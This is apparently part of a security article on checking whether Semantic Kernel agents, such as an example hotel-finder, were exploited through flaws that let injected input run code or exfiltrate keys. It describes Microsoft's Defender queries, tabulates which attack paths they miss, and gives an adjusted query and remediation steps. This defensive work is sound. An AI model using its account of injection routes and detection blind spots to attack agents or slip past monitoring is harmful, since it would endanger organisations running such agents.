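Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone attacked an agent earlier. Microsoft advises teams to first determine when each deployment was vulnerable, from when they installed an affected version to when they installed the fixed one. For example, a company that deployed its hotel agent on 1 August 2025 and upgraded on 20 February 2026 would have almost seven months of activity to examine.

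GitHub's advisory for the search-filter flaw lists every version of the Python SDK before the fix as affected. An attack through an agent's search function probably wasn't possible before June 2025, when Microsoft added the default filter function that pasted the city into code.

Microsoft recommends looking on the host for three kinds of evidence from that period:

- **Child processes**, which are programs that the agent process started. A hotel finder has no obvious reason to open a command shell.
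- **Outbound connections** to addresses that the agent doesn't normally use.
- **Files that run automatically**, such as a new script in the Windows Startup folder.

A start-up script saved through the file-transfer flaw before the upgrade can still run afterwards, so investigators still need to search for start-up files after upgrading. Windows starts the script at sign-in, so it won't appear as a child of the agent process. Investigators are more likely to find it by looking for a record of the agent process creating the file.

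If the application logged its function calls, those logs may be more informative than the host's. They would show a city name containing Python code, or a download to an unexpected folder, even if the attack failed. They would also help detect file theft, which leaves little trace on the host because the upload function sends a private key to the same Azure service as an ordinary spreadsheet and doesn't need to start a new program.

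### What Microsoft's queries find

Microsoft published two queries for Defender, its security product, which records activity on a company's computers. Both look for suspicious child processes.

The broader query looks for a parent process whose command line or folder path contains "semantic kernel", with or without a space, hyphen or underscore between the words. It reports a match if that process started one of 21 Windows programs, such as `cmd.exe`, `powershell.exe` or `curl.exe`. The narrower query covers only parents named `dotnet.exe` whose command line contains "semantic kernel", "SKAgent" or "kernel.run", and checks for eight child programs.

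| Activity | Do the queries find it? |
|---|---|
| Python, running from a folder named `semantic-kernel-demo`, starts `cmd.exe` | Yes |
| `python.exe hotel_agent.py`, running from `C:\hotel`, starts `cmd.exe` | No, because the name and path don't mention Semantic Kernel |
| A C# agent named `HotelAgent.exe` in `C:\hotel` starts PowerShell | No, for the same reason |
| An agent on Linux starts `bash` | No, because the list contains only Windows names such as `bash.exe` |
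| Injected Python code reads a key and sends it away without starting a program | No, because there is no child process |
| The agent saves a script in the Startup folder | No, because the queries don't examine file events |

The second row is probably the most common arrangement. Developers name a program after what it does, and neither the command nor the path to Python normally includes the name of a library the program uses. An empty result from these queries is therefore very weak evidence that an agent is safe. A match doesn't prove an attack either, since some agents start PowerShell or `curl` as part of their work.

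The dates are also a problem. Both queries search only the last 30 days. If the hotel company had run them on 7 May, the day Microsoft published them, they would have covered the period from 7 April, when its agent had been safe for more than six weeks. The company would need to search the actual period of exposure and use the agent's real name:

```text
DeviceProcessEvents
| where Timestamp between (datetime(2025-08-01) .. datetime(2026-02-21))
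| where InitiatingProcessCommandLine has "hotel_agent.py"
```

This version returns every program that the agent started, including any that Microsoft's list of suspicious programs omits. The results should be short for an agent that only searches hotels. Replacing `DeviceProcessEvents` with `DeviceFileEvents` or `DeviceNetworkEvents` shows the files that the agent changed or the connections it made. The search works only if the company still has logs from those months.

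Microsoft advises treating the whole host as compromised if an investigator finds suspicious activity. The team should examine the machine, work out which data and systems it could reach, and rotate every credential and token available to the agent by issuing new ones and cancelling the old. It makes sense to clean or replace the host before issuing the new credentials, because an attacker who still controls it could read them.

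A team that finds no signs of an attack still can't rule out that someone copied a key, especially if its agent could call the vulnerable upload function and nobody recorded the calls. Replacing the keys that the agent could read may take an afternoon, which is probably less work than trying to prove that nobody copied them.
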